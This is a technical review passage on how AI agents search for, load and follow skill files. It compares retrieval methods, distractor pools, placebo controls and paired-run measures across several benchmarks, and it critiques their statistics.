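*Skill-Use* addresses both limitations, although it doesn't include a search. Han, Xu and colleagues chose skills with instructions that can be checked against the agent's actions, such as a required order of steps or a forbidden command. They scored how often the agent opened the skill, how much of the required procedure it followed and how well it avoided what the skill prohibits. Some of the weaker models failed mainly by not opening the skill. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the skill a third as often as Claude Opus 4.8, but once they had opened it, both followed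 63.8% of the required procedure.

No model did better than that in either harness, so even strong models could get much better at applying skills. GPT-5.5 almost always opened the skill, but followed 62.5% of the procedure in Claude Code and 49.0% in Codex. These scores measure how closely an agent follows the skill, not whether it succeeds at the task. They also include steps that an agent would have taken without the skill. The published averages imply that GLM-5.1 met roughly a third of the requirements on tasks where it never opened the skill.

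Long tasks may also need several skills. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures loading separately from task success, calculates that an agent with a 60% chance of loading each of four skills will load all four only 13% of the time, if the chances are independent.

In SRA-Bench, the system also runs the search, using the problem's original wording. This makes the right skill harder to find when the wording doesn't mention the method needed, as in a logic puzzle told as a story. *SkillBrowser* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) reran most of the benchmark's design on five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus, but let the model decide when to search and what to search for. Average accuracy was higher than with either an inserted search result or a forced choice. However, the models often failed to search when a skill would have helped, so the earlier problem of not loading skills now occurred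 at the search step.

The results for Qwen3.6-Plus on TheoremQA fit the distinction between picking a skill and deciding to use one. In one test with 16 candidates, the model loaded the right skill 99.5% of the time. In another, it did so only 71.2% of the time with four candidates and 7.1% with 512. The number of candidates can't explain why it did worse with four than with 16, so the tests must differ in some other way. Probably the first came closer to forcing the model to choose a skill, while the second let it decide whether to load one. If so, the model can almost always recognise the right skill in a short list, but it often doesn't load it unless it has to.

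## Experiments that change the search method or the pool of skills

If a model often doesn't open the right skill even when the search finds it, finding it more often may barely improve the model's results. Several experiments test this by changing the search method or the pool of skills while keeping the model and tasks the same.

### One query or several

Before running their six conditions, Liu and colleagues compared five ways of searching their 34,198 skills. The simplest used the whole task description as a single query and compared it with each skill's name and description using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In the other four, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the search in Claude Code. It searched for each part of the task separately and reworded queries that returned poor matches.

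| Search method | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, matched by meaning | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude searches by keyword | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude searches by meaning | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude searches both ways | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude searches both ways, including the skills' full text | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Letting Claude write the queries, with the same kind of search, raised recall at 5 by 16.1 points. Task descriptions often don't mention the method needed, as in SRA-Bench's logic puzzles. Ye and colleagues tested search on those puzzles using a pool of only 16 skills that included the right one. BM25, with the puzzle's text as the query, put the right skill in the first five results 28.7% of the time, no better than drawing five of the 16 at random (31%). When Qwen3-8B was given the 16 descriptions, it loaded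 the right skill every time.

Claude's keyword searches did worse than a single query matched by meaning, even though Claude could reword them. Recall barely rose between the third result and the tenth, so most of the missing skills weren't in the results. A likely cause is the search tool's SQLite database, whose text search by default returns only entries that contain every word of the query. Yang and colleagues ran BM25 on the same collection with software that ranks every skill and got a recall at 5 of 39.1%. The tasks and queries differed somewhat, but Claude's 26.6% probably reflects strict matching more than keyword search in general. ClawHub's search, which returned nothing for the sales-chart request, is similarly strict.

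Liu and colleagues used only the last method in the table for their task runs, so we can't tell from their comparison whether an agent with 65.5% recall does better work than one with 47.0%.

### SkillSeek and task results

Yang and colleagues did measure task results. Their search system, SkillSeek, works in five steps:

1. Before any task starts, a language model gives each skill four tags. A skill for comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet gets "pdf, compare, excel, xlsx".
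2. During a task, the agent writes a query of 5 to 15 words.
3. An embedding model compares the query with the name, description and tags of every skill, and keeps the 20 closest.
4. A second model, called a reranker, reads the query alongside each of the 20 skills and scores how well they match.
5. The agent sees the names and descriptions of the top five and can load any of them in full.

The third step is fast because the system can turn the skills into numbers in advance. The reranker has to process each skill together with the query, which is usually more accurate but too slow for thousands of skills. The whole search takes about a second on an ordinary processor and uses no language-model tokens.

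Yang and colleagues tested two pools of skills: SkillsBench's own 192 and Liu and colleagues' collection of about 34,000. Two models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.7, attempted each of 89 SkillsBench tasks once per search method in the OpenHands harness. Attempts earned partial credit for passing some of a task's checks, so the scores are higher than they would be under SkillsBench's own rules.

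| Average score | Qwen3.5, 192 skills | MiniMax, 192 skills | Qwen3.5, 34,000 skills | MiniMax, 34,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.2% | 26.7% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| BM25 | 43.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 34.6% |
| SkillSeek | 48.0% | 37.1% | 40.9% | 34.6% |
| SkillSeek with the reranker Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 43.0% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 34.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' search, run by the agent | 47.0% | 37.8% | 41.7% | 33.5% |
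| The same search, then rewriting for the task | 39.7% | 34.4% | 44.2% | 32.9% |

Every search method scored 4.5 to 12.8 points higher than having no skills. This is good evidence that searching helped, but all 20 comparisons rely on the same two no-skill runs. If one of those runs scored low by chance, every gain for that model would be inflated.

The differences between search methods are much less certain. In the large pool, SkillSeek's recall at 5 was 47.8% and BM25's was 39.1%, but Qwen3.5 scored 1.1 points lower with SkillSeek. The extra recall may still have helped by an amount too small to detect with 89 single attempts. Even if having the right skill raised the score by 17 points, 8.7 points of extra recall would add only about 1.5 points.

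Yang and colleagues repeated one MiniMax setting three times, found a standard deviation of about 1 point, and treat differences below 2 points as noise. That threshold is too low, because a difference between two scores is noisier than either score, and a standard deviation of 1 point implies a margin of nearly 3. SkillSeek with Qwen3.5 also scored 40.9% in the main experiment and 36.0% in a later one with the same settings. Yang and colleagues attribute this 4.9-point gap to running more tasks at once. Whatever its cause, the gap is unrelated to search and is larger than the whole spread between search methods in the large pool. The MiniMax results are even less reliable, because errors and timeouts affected more than half of its attempts.

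The costs differ more clearly than the scores. With Qwen3.5 and the large pool, one pass through the 89 tasks cost $27.41 with no skills and $27.54 with SkillSeek. The cost rose to $39.43 when the agent ran Liu and colleagues' search itself, because the agent took extra turns to write queries. Searching and then rewriting the skills cost $51.30, and the rewriting accounted for about half of that. This was about 27 cents more per task than SkillSeek. Search with rewriting scored 3.3 points higher than standard SkillSeek, but SkillSeek with the other reranker matched that score for about the same cost as using no skills.

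This comparison is somewhat unfair to rewriting because Yang and colleagues limited the rewriting agent to ten commands and three finished skills. Liu and colleagues set no such limits, and their original version might score higher but would probably cost more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the methods reached similar scores in their runs.

They also made the agents search. The system prompt told the agent to search before doing anything else, and the first message told it to load at least one skill before starting work. With only the system prompt instruction, agents searched on roughly 40% to 60% of tasks. With both, they searched on 95.5%. The scores in the table therefore apply to agents that almost always search and load something. An agent left to decide for itself could ignore the results when none of them fit, but it would also search less often, so a better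 search engine would make even less difference.

### The helpfulness gap

Yang and colleagues define a "helpfulness gap" to explain why higher recall didn't bring higher scores. For each search method, they split the tasks into hits, where at least one right skill was in the top five results, and misses, where none was. The gap is the average score on hits minus the average score on misses.

The researchers compared the agent's scores on tasks where the search had succeeded and tasks where it had missed, for several rerankers, using Qwen3.5 and the large pool. A commercial reranker from Voyage AI had the highest recall, 72.2%, but the agent scored 2.5 points lower when the search had succeeded than when it had missed. With Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the agent scored 14.9 points higher when the search had succeeded. Yet its average scores were almost the same, at 43.5% with the Voyage AI reranker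 and 45.0% with Qwen3-Reranker-8B.

Yang and colleagues note that the agent went with the first result on about 65% of tasks. The right skill therefore does little good if it is ranked fourth, and the agent may do worse if a poor skill is ranked first. Yang and colleagues suggest that Voyage's reranker, trained on general web-style search, gives the top spot to skills that resemble the request but don't help with it. If so, search for this agent should be judged by the usefulness of the first result rather than by recall at 5.

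That may well be true, but the helpfulness gap is weak evidence for it. They read a negative gap as a sign that finding the right skill confused the agent, but the hits and misses are different tasks, with the bias that any such comparison brings. The gap can even change sign when skills have no effect at all. Suppose an agent passes the same 40 of 100 tasks whatever the search returns:

| | Search A | Search B |
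|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 80 |
| Passes on hits | 25 (50%) | 28 (35%) |
| Misses | 50 | 20 |
| Passes on misses | 15 (30%) | 12 (60%) |
| Helpfulness gap | +20 points | −25 points |

Search B finds the right skill for 30 more tasks, and most of these happen to be hard. Its gap is negative because these hard tasks now count as hits instead of misses. A reranker with unusually high recall, like Voyage's, leaves so few misses that a few easy tasks among them can make the gap negative.

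The real gaps are also very noisy. If 72.2% of the 89 tasks were hits, Voyage's gap compares about 64 hits with 25 misses. Most attempts score close to 0 or 1, so a comparison this small has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and neither −2.5 nor +14.9 is clearly different from zero.

Subtracting each task's no-skill score before averaging would remove most of the difference in difficulty. Yang and colleagues already ran the same tasks without skills, so this would require no new experiments, though more attempts per task would make the result more reliable.

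### Larger pools and similar distractors

A larger pool contains more potentially useful skills but also more distractors. Yang and colleagues skipped the search and gave the agent an entire pool. In a pilot with the open model gpt-oss-120b and three attempts per task, the average score was 38.4% with no skills, 48.4% with the one to three right skills, and 38.7% with all 192 skills. The full pool included the right skills, yet the gain almost vanished. The agent used about 158,000 extra tokens per attempt, too few to have had 192 full texts in view, so it probably saw mostly names and descriptions and had to choose among them.

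*Demystifying Agent Skills* varied the pool more systematically. The researchers placed each SkillsBench task's right skill in pools of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The distractors were random skills, skills similar to the right one, or skills unlike it. They then took three separate measurements:

- **Search.** An embedding model ranked the pool by its match with the task, and the researchers checked whether the right skill came first.
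- **Choice.** An agent read the task and named the skills it would use, but didn't do the task.
- **Use.** An agent did the task with the whole pool installed, and the researchers checked its log for the skills it had opened or used.

None of the measurements used results from another. The second and third used Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the table averages their results. Precision is the share of the skills an agent chose or used that were correct.

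| | Random, 5 skills | Random, 100 skills | Similar, 5 skills | Similar, 100 skills | Unlike, 5 skills | Unlike, 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranks the right skill first | 97.7% | 84.1% | 70.5% | 53.4% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Precision of choice | 78.1% | 69.8% | 53.1% | 43.7% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Precision of use | 25.9% | 4.4% | 34.5% | 3.7% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Task success | 31.8% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

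Similar distractors made the right skill much harder to identify. The embedding model did worse with four similar distractors than with 99 random ones. A registry's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to search. Fifty skills for editing PDFs may be harder to search than thousands on unrelated subjects. Size still matters, though, as *The Router Within* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy in picking skills falls with the logarithm of the number installed, so each doubling lowers it by about the same number of points.

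Averaged over the three kinds of distractor, precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, as mentioned earlier, while task success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. At first glance, agents seem to have become much worse at choosing skills without this affecting their task success.

Most of the fall in precision comes from having more wrong skills in the pool, since the published figures imply only one right skill per task. With 100 skills installed, Gemini's precision was 0.7%, but it still used the right skill in about 65% of attempts. An agent that opened all 100 skills in two thirds of its attempts, and none in the rest, would get almost exactly these figures. Gemini may have read through the folders in bulk, which the researchers' method would count as using every skill. GPT-5.4 was more selective, and its precision fell sevenfold, from 42.3% to 5.9%, while the pool grew twentyfold.

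Both agents opened the right skill about as often in large pools as in small ones. The rate went from 68% to 65% for Gemini and from 59% to 63% for GPT-5.4. This makes their stable success less surprising, because they still read the instructions they needed.

It could also mean that the skills added nothing in pools of any size. Ruling this out would take a no-skill run with the same tasks and models, which the researchers don't report. The no-skill scores elsewhere in their study come from a different selection of tasks and, in Codex, from an older model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 34% of SkillsBench tasks without skills in OpenHands and 37% with them here, which suggests a small gain at best, but the comparison is rough because the harness and the set of tasks are different.

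GPT-5.4's results with random distractors hint that the right skill did help:

| Random distractors, GPT-5.4 | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills | 50 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used the right skill | 41.6% | 59.7% | 69.3% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Task success | 24.3% | 35.5% | 40.9% | 35.0% | 44.8% |

Adding 95 random skills can't plausibly have improved GPT-5.4's work by 20 points. For some reason the model opened the right skill less often in the smallest pool, and its success rate rose and fell with how often it opened that skill. This could be because the skill helped, or because technical failures ended some attempts before the model had opened any skill. But when the distractors were similar skills, success stayed between 40.7% and 44.5% while use of the right skill fell from 72.4% to 54.3%, perhaps because the similar skills were good enough substitutes.

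### Whether to search the full text

A search engine can compare a query with each skill's name and description alone, or with its instructions as well. The results of two studies seem to conflict on which is better.

In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a pool of about 80,000 skills and searched it for skills to use in 75 SkillsBench tasks. Their strongest off-the-shelf system ranked a correct skill first for 68.0% of tasks when it could read the instructions, and for 24.0% when it could read only names and descriptions. Two other systems dropped by 37 and 39 percentage points under the same restriction. The descriptions leave out a great deal, with a median length of 21 words compared with 704 for the instructions.

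Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of making up for this. First, they trained two search models on the same examples, one using only names and descriptions and the other using the full text. The model limited to names and descriptions ranked a correct skill first for 51.3% of tasks, compared with 65.3% for the full-text model, so training recovered much of the loss but not all of it. They also had GPT-5.4-mini write richer descriptions from the full text, which raised the strongest off-the-shelf system from 24.0% to 61.3%. However, they rewrote descriptions only for the correct skills, which may have made those skills stand out from the rest of the pool. A registry that rewrote every description might gain less.

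Yang and colleagues instead found that the agent scored slightly lower when SkillSeek also searched the instructions. Qwen3.5 scored 33.8% when the search covered names and descriptions, 32.8% with the first 800 characters of the instructions added, and 36.0% with the four tags added instead. They blame distracting details in the instructions for the drop.

The two results mostly don't conflict. The drop from adding instructions is 1.0 point, which is within even Yang and colleagues' narrow margin for noise. The teams also measured different outcomes. Zheng and colleagues checked whether a right skill ranked first, and Yang and colleagues scored the finished work. If having the right skill is again worth 17 points, even a 40-point improvement in ranking would raise the score for finished work by only about 7 points.

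The set-ups differ in other ways that could matter:

- **Query.** Zheng and colleagues searched with the task description, which can run to thousands of characters and may share details with a skill's instructions. Yang and colleagues' agent wrote a summary of 5 to 15 words, which a short description can match well enough.
- **Amount of text.** Zheng and colleagues let their search model read up to 2,500 characters of the instructions, three times as much as SkillSeek did. The opening of a skill file often repeats the description.
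- **Equivalent skills.** If the pool holds several skills that would do the job, reading the instructions may help a search find the one that SkillsBench lists, without helping the agent.

SkillsBench's tailored skills may also exaggerate the value of full text, because their instructions may echo the task's wording. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by having Claude Opus 4.6 write user requests from only the names and descriptions of 6,006 public skills. These requests should favour searching names and descriptions, but searching the full text still worked consistently better. Full-text search also helped slightly in Liu and colleagues' comparison, raising recall at 5 from 63.5% to 65.5%, even though the instructions counted for only 5% of the match by meaning.

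Full text therefore seems to help find the intended skill. It is unclear whether it helps agents finish more tasks, because Yang and colleagues' small experiment is the only one here that tested this.

### When better search improves results

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,392 requests, which is large enough to rank search methods reliably. Many of the requests need two or three skills. BM25's recall at 10 was 59.4%, and the best general-purpose embedding model reached 76.2%. A model they trained on skill requests reached 93.3%. Training helped most with requests that needed several skills. One small embedding model returned all three correct skills in its top ten for 1.8% of three-skill requests before training and 42.1% after.

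Exact matching had made all the methods look worse than they were. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to find interchangeable skills in the pool, then gave credit for any of them. Ranking-quality scores rose by about 3 points on average, but the order of the 19 methods didn't change. So a benchmark can understate how often search succeeds and still rank search methods correctly.

No agent does the task in these offline tests. Kang and colleagues also connected their smaller trained model to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and ran 80 Terminal-Bench tasks five times each. Claude passed 65.5% of attempts without the search, at an average cost of 86 cents each, and 65.8% with it, at 78 cents. The search had done very well offline but made no measurable difference to success here. But nobody wrote skills for these tasks, and the pool may have held little that could help. Kang and colleagues also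 note that a better ranking doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the skills well.

Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test, using tasks for which correct skills exist. Four models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) attempted the 75 tasks three times each in Claude Code. The harness showed them the names and descriptions of skills found by either the strongest off-the-shelf search system or SkillRouter, which Zheng and colleagues had trained for the purpose.

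| | Right skill ranked first | Pass rate with 1 result | Pass rate with 10 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | – | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Off-the-shelf search | 68.0% | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| SkillRouter | 74.0% | 27.6% | 27.8% |
| Right skills handed over | – | 32.7% | 32.7% |

The off-the-shelf search kept about 60% of the gain from the right skills, and SkillRouter kept 72%. These shares are similar to the 68% that Kimi K2.5 kept in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and much higher than the 30% that Claude Opus 4.6 kept there.

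The trained system's lead of about 2 points is consistent with better ranking leading to better results. If ranking a right skill first adds 17.8 points on a task, doing so on an extra 6% of tasks should add about 1 point overall. But with 900 attempts per condition, the margin of error is around 4 points, so the lead could also be chance.

Showing ten results instead of one had little effect on the average pass rate, possibly because it helped some tasks and hurt others. With SkillRouter, the pass rate fell from 29.9% to 26.0% on tasks that need a single skill and rose from 26.5% to 28.6% on tasks that need several. The off-the-shelf search showed the same pattern. A longer list can supply a second or third skill that a task needs, but on a one-skill task most of the list is distractors. The single-skill result is tentative because it comes from only 24 tasks.

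Ye and colleagues found clearer gains on SRA-Bench. In one comparison, the harness searched with the problem's own text and inserted whatever it found, so the model couldn't leave a skill unopened. Replacing BM25 with their search tool, SkillGrep, raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points across five models and four sets of problems.

The gain was much larger on ToolQA's look-up questions. Average accuracy across the five models was 26.6% when they were given SkillGrep's results, 51.2% when they used the same tool but decided when to search and what to ask, and 68.2% when they were given the right skill. Each model answered only 100 questions, but all five improved when they controlled their own searches, by between 11 and 43 points. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison, query quality seems to matter a great deal, although the models also gained control over when to search.

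### Searches that return nothing

Most of these systems always return their top few results, even when nothing in the pool fits the task. SkillGrep returns nothing if every skill lacks a capability the agent has asked for, if every skill needs a kind of input the agent doesn't have, or if no match scores above a set threshold. Kang and colleagues' system likewise inserts a skill only if the skill is similar enough to the request.

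SkillBrowser also lets the model skip the search. To see whether this helps, Ye and colleagues sorted the problems by each model's results in two earlier runs, one with no skill and one with the right skill. They call a skill unnecessary if the model solved the problem both times, and beneficial if it solved the problem only with the skill.

On problems where a skill was unnecessary, accuracy was 93.2% when the harness always inserted SkillGrep's results and 97.9% when the model chose whether to search. Some of the shortfall from 100% is ordinary variation, because a model sometimes fails a problem it solved before. But the problems were the same for both methods, so the 4.7-point difference suggests that unneeded skills do some harm.

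On problems where a skill helped, the scores depended on the model. GLM-5.1 searched on 84.0% of these problems and scored 85.3%, better than the 77.1% it scored when the harness always inserted search results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite searched on only 34.0% and scored 26.2%, compared with 74.5% when the harness always inserted them. Because they could skip the search, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini both failed many problems that a skill would have solved.

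Across the five models, the choice gained about 320 correct answers on problems where a skill was unnecessary and lost about 65 on problems where one was beneficial. It still helped overall because the first kind of problem was more than three times as common. In work where agents need skills more often, it could easily lose more correct answers than it gains.

SkillGrep's own ability to return no skills contributed little, and perhaps nothing, on ToolQA. The models searched in 383 of 500 attempts. Every search loaded five skills, so the models received none only when they didn't search. In 105 of the searches, none of the five skills was the right one.

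## Paired runs on the tasks where the agent chose to search

When a model can skip the search, as in SkillBrowser, the tasks it searches on aren't a random sample. Comparing its results on searched and unsearched tasks therefore has the same bias as comparing search hits with misses. Cho and Park instead run every task twice, with and without a tool for searching a skill library, and compare the two runs.

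The bias may also affect Han and colleagues' finding in *Skill-Use* that GLM-5.1 follows a skill as closely as Claude Opus 4.8 once it has opened one. GLM-5.1 opened far fewer skills, and those may have had easier procedures.

### Helpful and harmful flips

A helpful flip is a task that the agent fails without skill access and solves with it. A harmful flip is the reverse. Cho and Park use these counts for two measures:

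- **Overall effect.** Subtract harmful flips from helpful ones and divide by the number of tasks. This is the gain from having access to the pool.
- **Searched-task effect.** Do the same, but only for tasks where the agent's search returned at least one skill.

(Their names for these are the Overall Skill-Access Effect and the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect.)

Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

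| | Search returned a skill | No skill returned | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Solved in both runs | 26 | 27 | 53 |
| Helpful flips | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Harmful flips | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Failed in both runs | 6 | 24 | 30 |

On the 40 tasks where the agent chose to search, it solved 28 (70%) with access and 32 (80%) without. It solved 2 of them only with access and 6 only without, so the searched-task effect is (2 − 6)/40, or −10 points. With access, the agent also solved 33 of the other 60 tasks (55%), so naively comparing searched tasks with the rest gives +15 points. That difference is positive because the agent searched on easier tasks, and it solved only 50% of the rest without access.

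If s is the share of tasks where the search returned a skill, the two measures are linked by

overall effect = s × searched-task effect + (1 − s) × effect on the other tasks

In the example, this is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 5 = −1 point, which matches the 8 helpful and 9 harmful flips.

The effect on the other tasks may not be zero, even though the agent received no skill there, because its prompt still described a search tool and chance alone will flip some results. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, Zhang (2026) advises reporting s along with the effects, because readers need it to work out the effect on the other tasks.

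### Results from 17 models

Cho and Park tested 17 models on samples of 80 problems, drawn from MBPP+ and HumanEval+ for short Python problems and from Math500 for mathematics. The coding pool held nine skills on techniques such as binary search, and the mathematics pool held eight on techniques such as factoring. A model could search up to three times per problem. Each search loaded the full text of BM25's top three results into the model's context, so the model chose whether to search but not which results to load.

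On the coding problems, 13 models searched often enough to analyse. Across four samples, this gives 52 comparisons between the naive figure and the searched-task effect. The two had opposite signs in 17 comparisons. In ten of these, searching appeared to help but the paired runs showed a loss, and the other seven showed the reverse. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 7.0 points lower on the HumanEval+ problems where it searched than on the others, but its score on the searched problems was 15.5 points higher than without access.

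Some of these reversals are weak evidence. In seven of the 17, the searched-task effect was smaller than 5 points, which is only a few flips. The naive figure can be even less reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 has one of the most striking reversals, +46.2 points by the naive comparison and −23.1 by the paired one, but it received a skill on 78 of the 80 problems in that sample, so the naive comparison is between 78 problems and two. The paired figure is much more reliable, with 19 harmful flips and one helpful one.

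Llama-3.3-70B's reversal on Math500 has more data on both sides of the comparison. The naive comparison gives +14.2 points, but on the 99 problems where a search returned a skill, 42 flips were harmful and only three were helpful, for a searched-task effect of −39.4 points. The overall effect was −42.1 points. The published percentages fit a total of 240 problems, so Llama must have lost about 44 points on the 141 problems where it received no skill.

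Those figures also explain the +14.2. About 10 points come from Llama searching on problems it found easier, and the remaining 5 from access doing slightly less harm on those problems than on the others. The naive comparison can't detect harm that affects both groups equally.

Like Llama, Qwen2.5-7B did badly on Math500 without reading a skill. It lost 65.8 points even though it never received one. A loss that large suggests a problem with the tool itself, perhaps malformed calls that ended up in the answer.

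### Filler, random skills and an empty tool

To test how much the skills' content mattered, Cho and Park repeated the MBPP+ runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, two of the models with strong reversals. They replaced the search results with uninformative filler, valid but irrelevant skills, or deliberately misleading skills. In a fourth version, the search tool was available but returned nothing.

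| Effect of access, in points | DeepSeek, searched tasks | DeepSeek, all tasks | Gemini, searched tasks | Gemini, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Misleading skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Empty tool | – | −10.0 | – | −15.4 |

Both models did worse with access in every version. The misleading skills did no more damage than the normal ones, so bad advice in the skills can't be the main cause. With the empty tool, both models lost at least 10 points without receiving any text, so much of the harm seems to come from having and using a search tool.

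It's harder to say how much, because the normal runs used three different samples of problems, while the control runs used one sample three times. On the problems they shared, Gemini did 4 to 14 points worse with normal skills than with filler, and DeepSeek did 0 to 4 points better. Only Gemini's 14-point difference was clearly not due to chance. Gemini's loss with filler, 14 harmful flips against five helpful ones, could also be due to chance.

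The harmful flips also suggest that the models rarely followed a bad skill. GPT-5.5 labelled 85 answers that had gone wrong after a search, and it marked 58 of them as showing no sign that the model had used the skill. Another eight, seven of them from DeepSeek, had the wrong output format, for example because text from the tool call had leaked into the answer. People who checked 50 of the cases often disagreed about the exact label, but their judgement of whether the model had engaged with the skill matched GPT-5.5's 84% of the time.

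Other experiments have found that simply having an unneeded tool available can do harm. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, with and without a tool that covered a related subject but couldn't answer them. Adding the tool cut correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

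Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0% in the same experiment, which makes its sharp drop on Math500 less surprising. But GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected, and adding one sentence to the system prompt raised Gemini's score to 64.4%. The harm therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and a developer may be able to remove much of it without changing the skills.

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates the accuracy lost by calling a tool from the accuracy gained from its output. On school mathematics problems padded with distracting text, GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.8% when it had to use the tool-calling format but had no tool, 48.8% with a dummy calculator, and 76.6% with a working one. The paper attributes the 37.9-point drop with the dummy calculator to the calling procedure. This probably overstates the procedure's effect, because a dummy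 calculator also withholds results that the model is relying on.

### Adding a placebo to the handed-skill run

When an agent is handed a skill, some of the gain, such as the 16 points in SkillsBench, may come from the presence of extra text rather than from the instructions in it. The extra text may also distract the agent, which would hide some of the instructions' value.

A placebo run can separate them. The experimenter gives the agent an irrelevant skill of the same length and format, in the same way as the right one. If P is the success rate in this run, and N and H are again the rates with no skill and with the right skill, then

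H − N = (H − P) + (P − N)

The first term after the equals sign is what the right instructions add over irrelevant ones, and the second is the effect of being given any skill at all. In the earlier invented example, the agent solved 30 tasks without a skill and 60 with the right one. If it solved 26 with a placebo, the right instructions would add 34 tasks and the extra text would reduce the total by 4. If it solved 38 with a placebo, 8 of the 30 extra tasks would come from being given a skill, regardless of its instructions.

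The loss from extra text also matters for search, because an agent incurs a similar loss whenever it loads a distractor. But P depends on the placebo. On searched tasks, Gemini lost 5.0 points with filler and 15.4 with irrelevant skills, perhaps because a model is more likely to try to follow a real skill. An irrelevant skill may also mislead an agent in ways the right skill wouldn't, in which case the extra text itself lowers the score by less than P − N suggests.

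*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports pass rates of 68.3% with no skills, 67.5% with generated data-science skills and 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies. The office-supply guidance is a placebo that helps test whether the skills had a benefit that the extra text cancelled. The skills beat the placebo by only 0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4), so any such benefit was small.

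In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models coding and data problems with no skills, with three skills from a keyword search, or with three irrelevant skills of similar length as a placebo. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% with no skills, 83% with the found skills and 84% with the placebo. The other three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) also did no better with the found skills than with the placebo.

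Sha and colleagues then wrote 18 tasks that asked for exact details from scientific studies, such as a reagent dose. Each answer was documented in one skill in their library. All four models scored 0% with no skill, with the placebo and with keyword search, which looked only at titles. When given the right skill, they scored 61% to 78%. The placebo adds little here because irrelevant text could not have supplied these details. It is more useful on tasks that agents sometimes solve without a skill, where extra text could change the result.

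*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of a coding skill, recommends using a placebo of equal length as a default control. The planned tests of newer models in *SkillBuffBench* don't include one.

### When the agent's own run selects the tasks

Running each task once with access and once without removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but not differences between runs of the same task. Zhang illustrates this with a case in which skills do nothing and every attempt has a 50% chance of success. Suppose the agent searches only in runs that will succeed. On the searched tasks, it passes 100% with access and 50% without, so the searched-task effect is +50 points even though the true effect is zero. If it searched only in runs that would fail, the searched-task effect would be −50 points.

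The bias disappears if the same random draw decides both runs. Cho and Park used the same random seed for both, but the prompts differed, so it's unclear how strongly the shared seed correlated the two runs.

This selection problem can't explain DeepSeek's losses on MBPP+. DeepSeek received skills on 97% of the tasks, which left almost no room for selection, and its overall effect (−15.8) was nearly identical to its searched-task effect (−15.9). Selection also can't affect any model's overall effect, because that measure includes every task. The overall effect is therefore the study's clearest evidence of harm, and it doesn't depend on the new searched-task measure.

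Cho and Park acknowledge that the searched-task effect is not an unbiased causal effect and doesn't measure a model's general ability to use skills. Their conclusion goes further and says the measure isolates the "true causal impact" of retrieved knowledge, but the controls contradict this, since losses also occurred when the tool returned nothing. They list further conditions that a finer causal analysis would need:

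- giving the agent the right skill
- returning only names and descriptions
- making the agent fetch a skill's full text as a separate step
- building several different skill pools
- having people judge the causes of individual failures

One way to avoid the selection problem is to intervene when the agent chooses whether to load a skill. *Skill or Skip?* builds its training pairs by pausing a run at such a point, then continuing it twice, once with the skill loaded and once without. Both branches share the same history, so earlier successes or mistakes can't explain a difference between them. Repeating the branches would measure the effect of loading the skill at that point, but not the effect of installing the library.

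### Longer tasks and newer models

Skills could add little on the problems Cho and Park used, because each problem requires only one function or one mathematical answer, and the skills cover techniques that most models already know. The pools are also so small that the top three results make up at least a third of the pool, however poorly they fit. Cho and Park also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which current agents usually rely on. Gemini lost 11 to 16 points whether a search returned one skill, three or five. On searched tasks, the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newer models in the study, changed by at most 3 points in every coding sample and on Math500.

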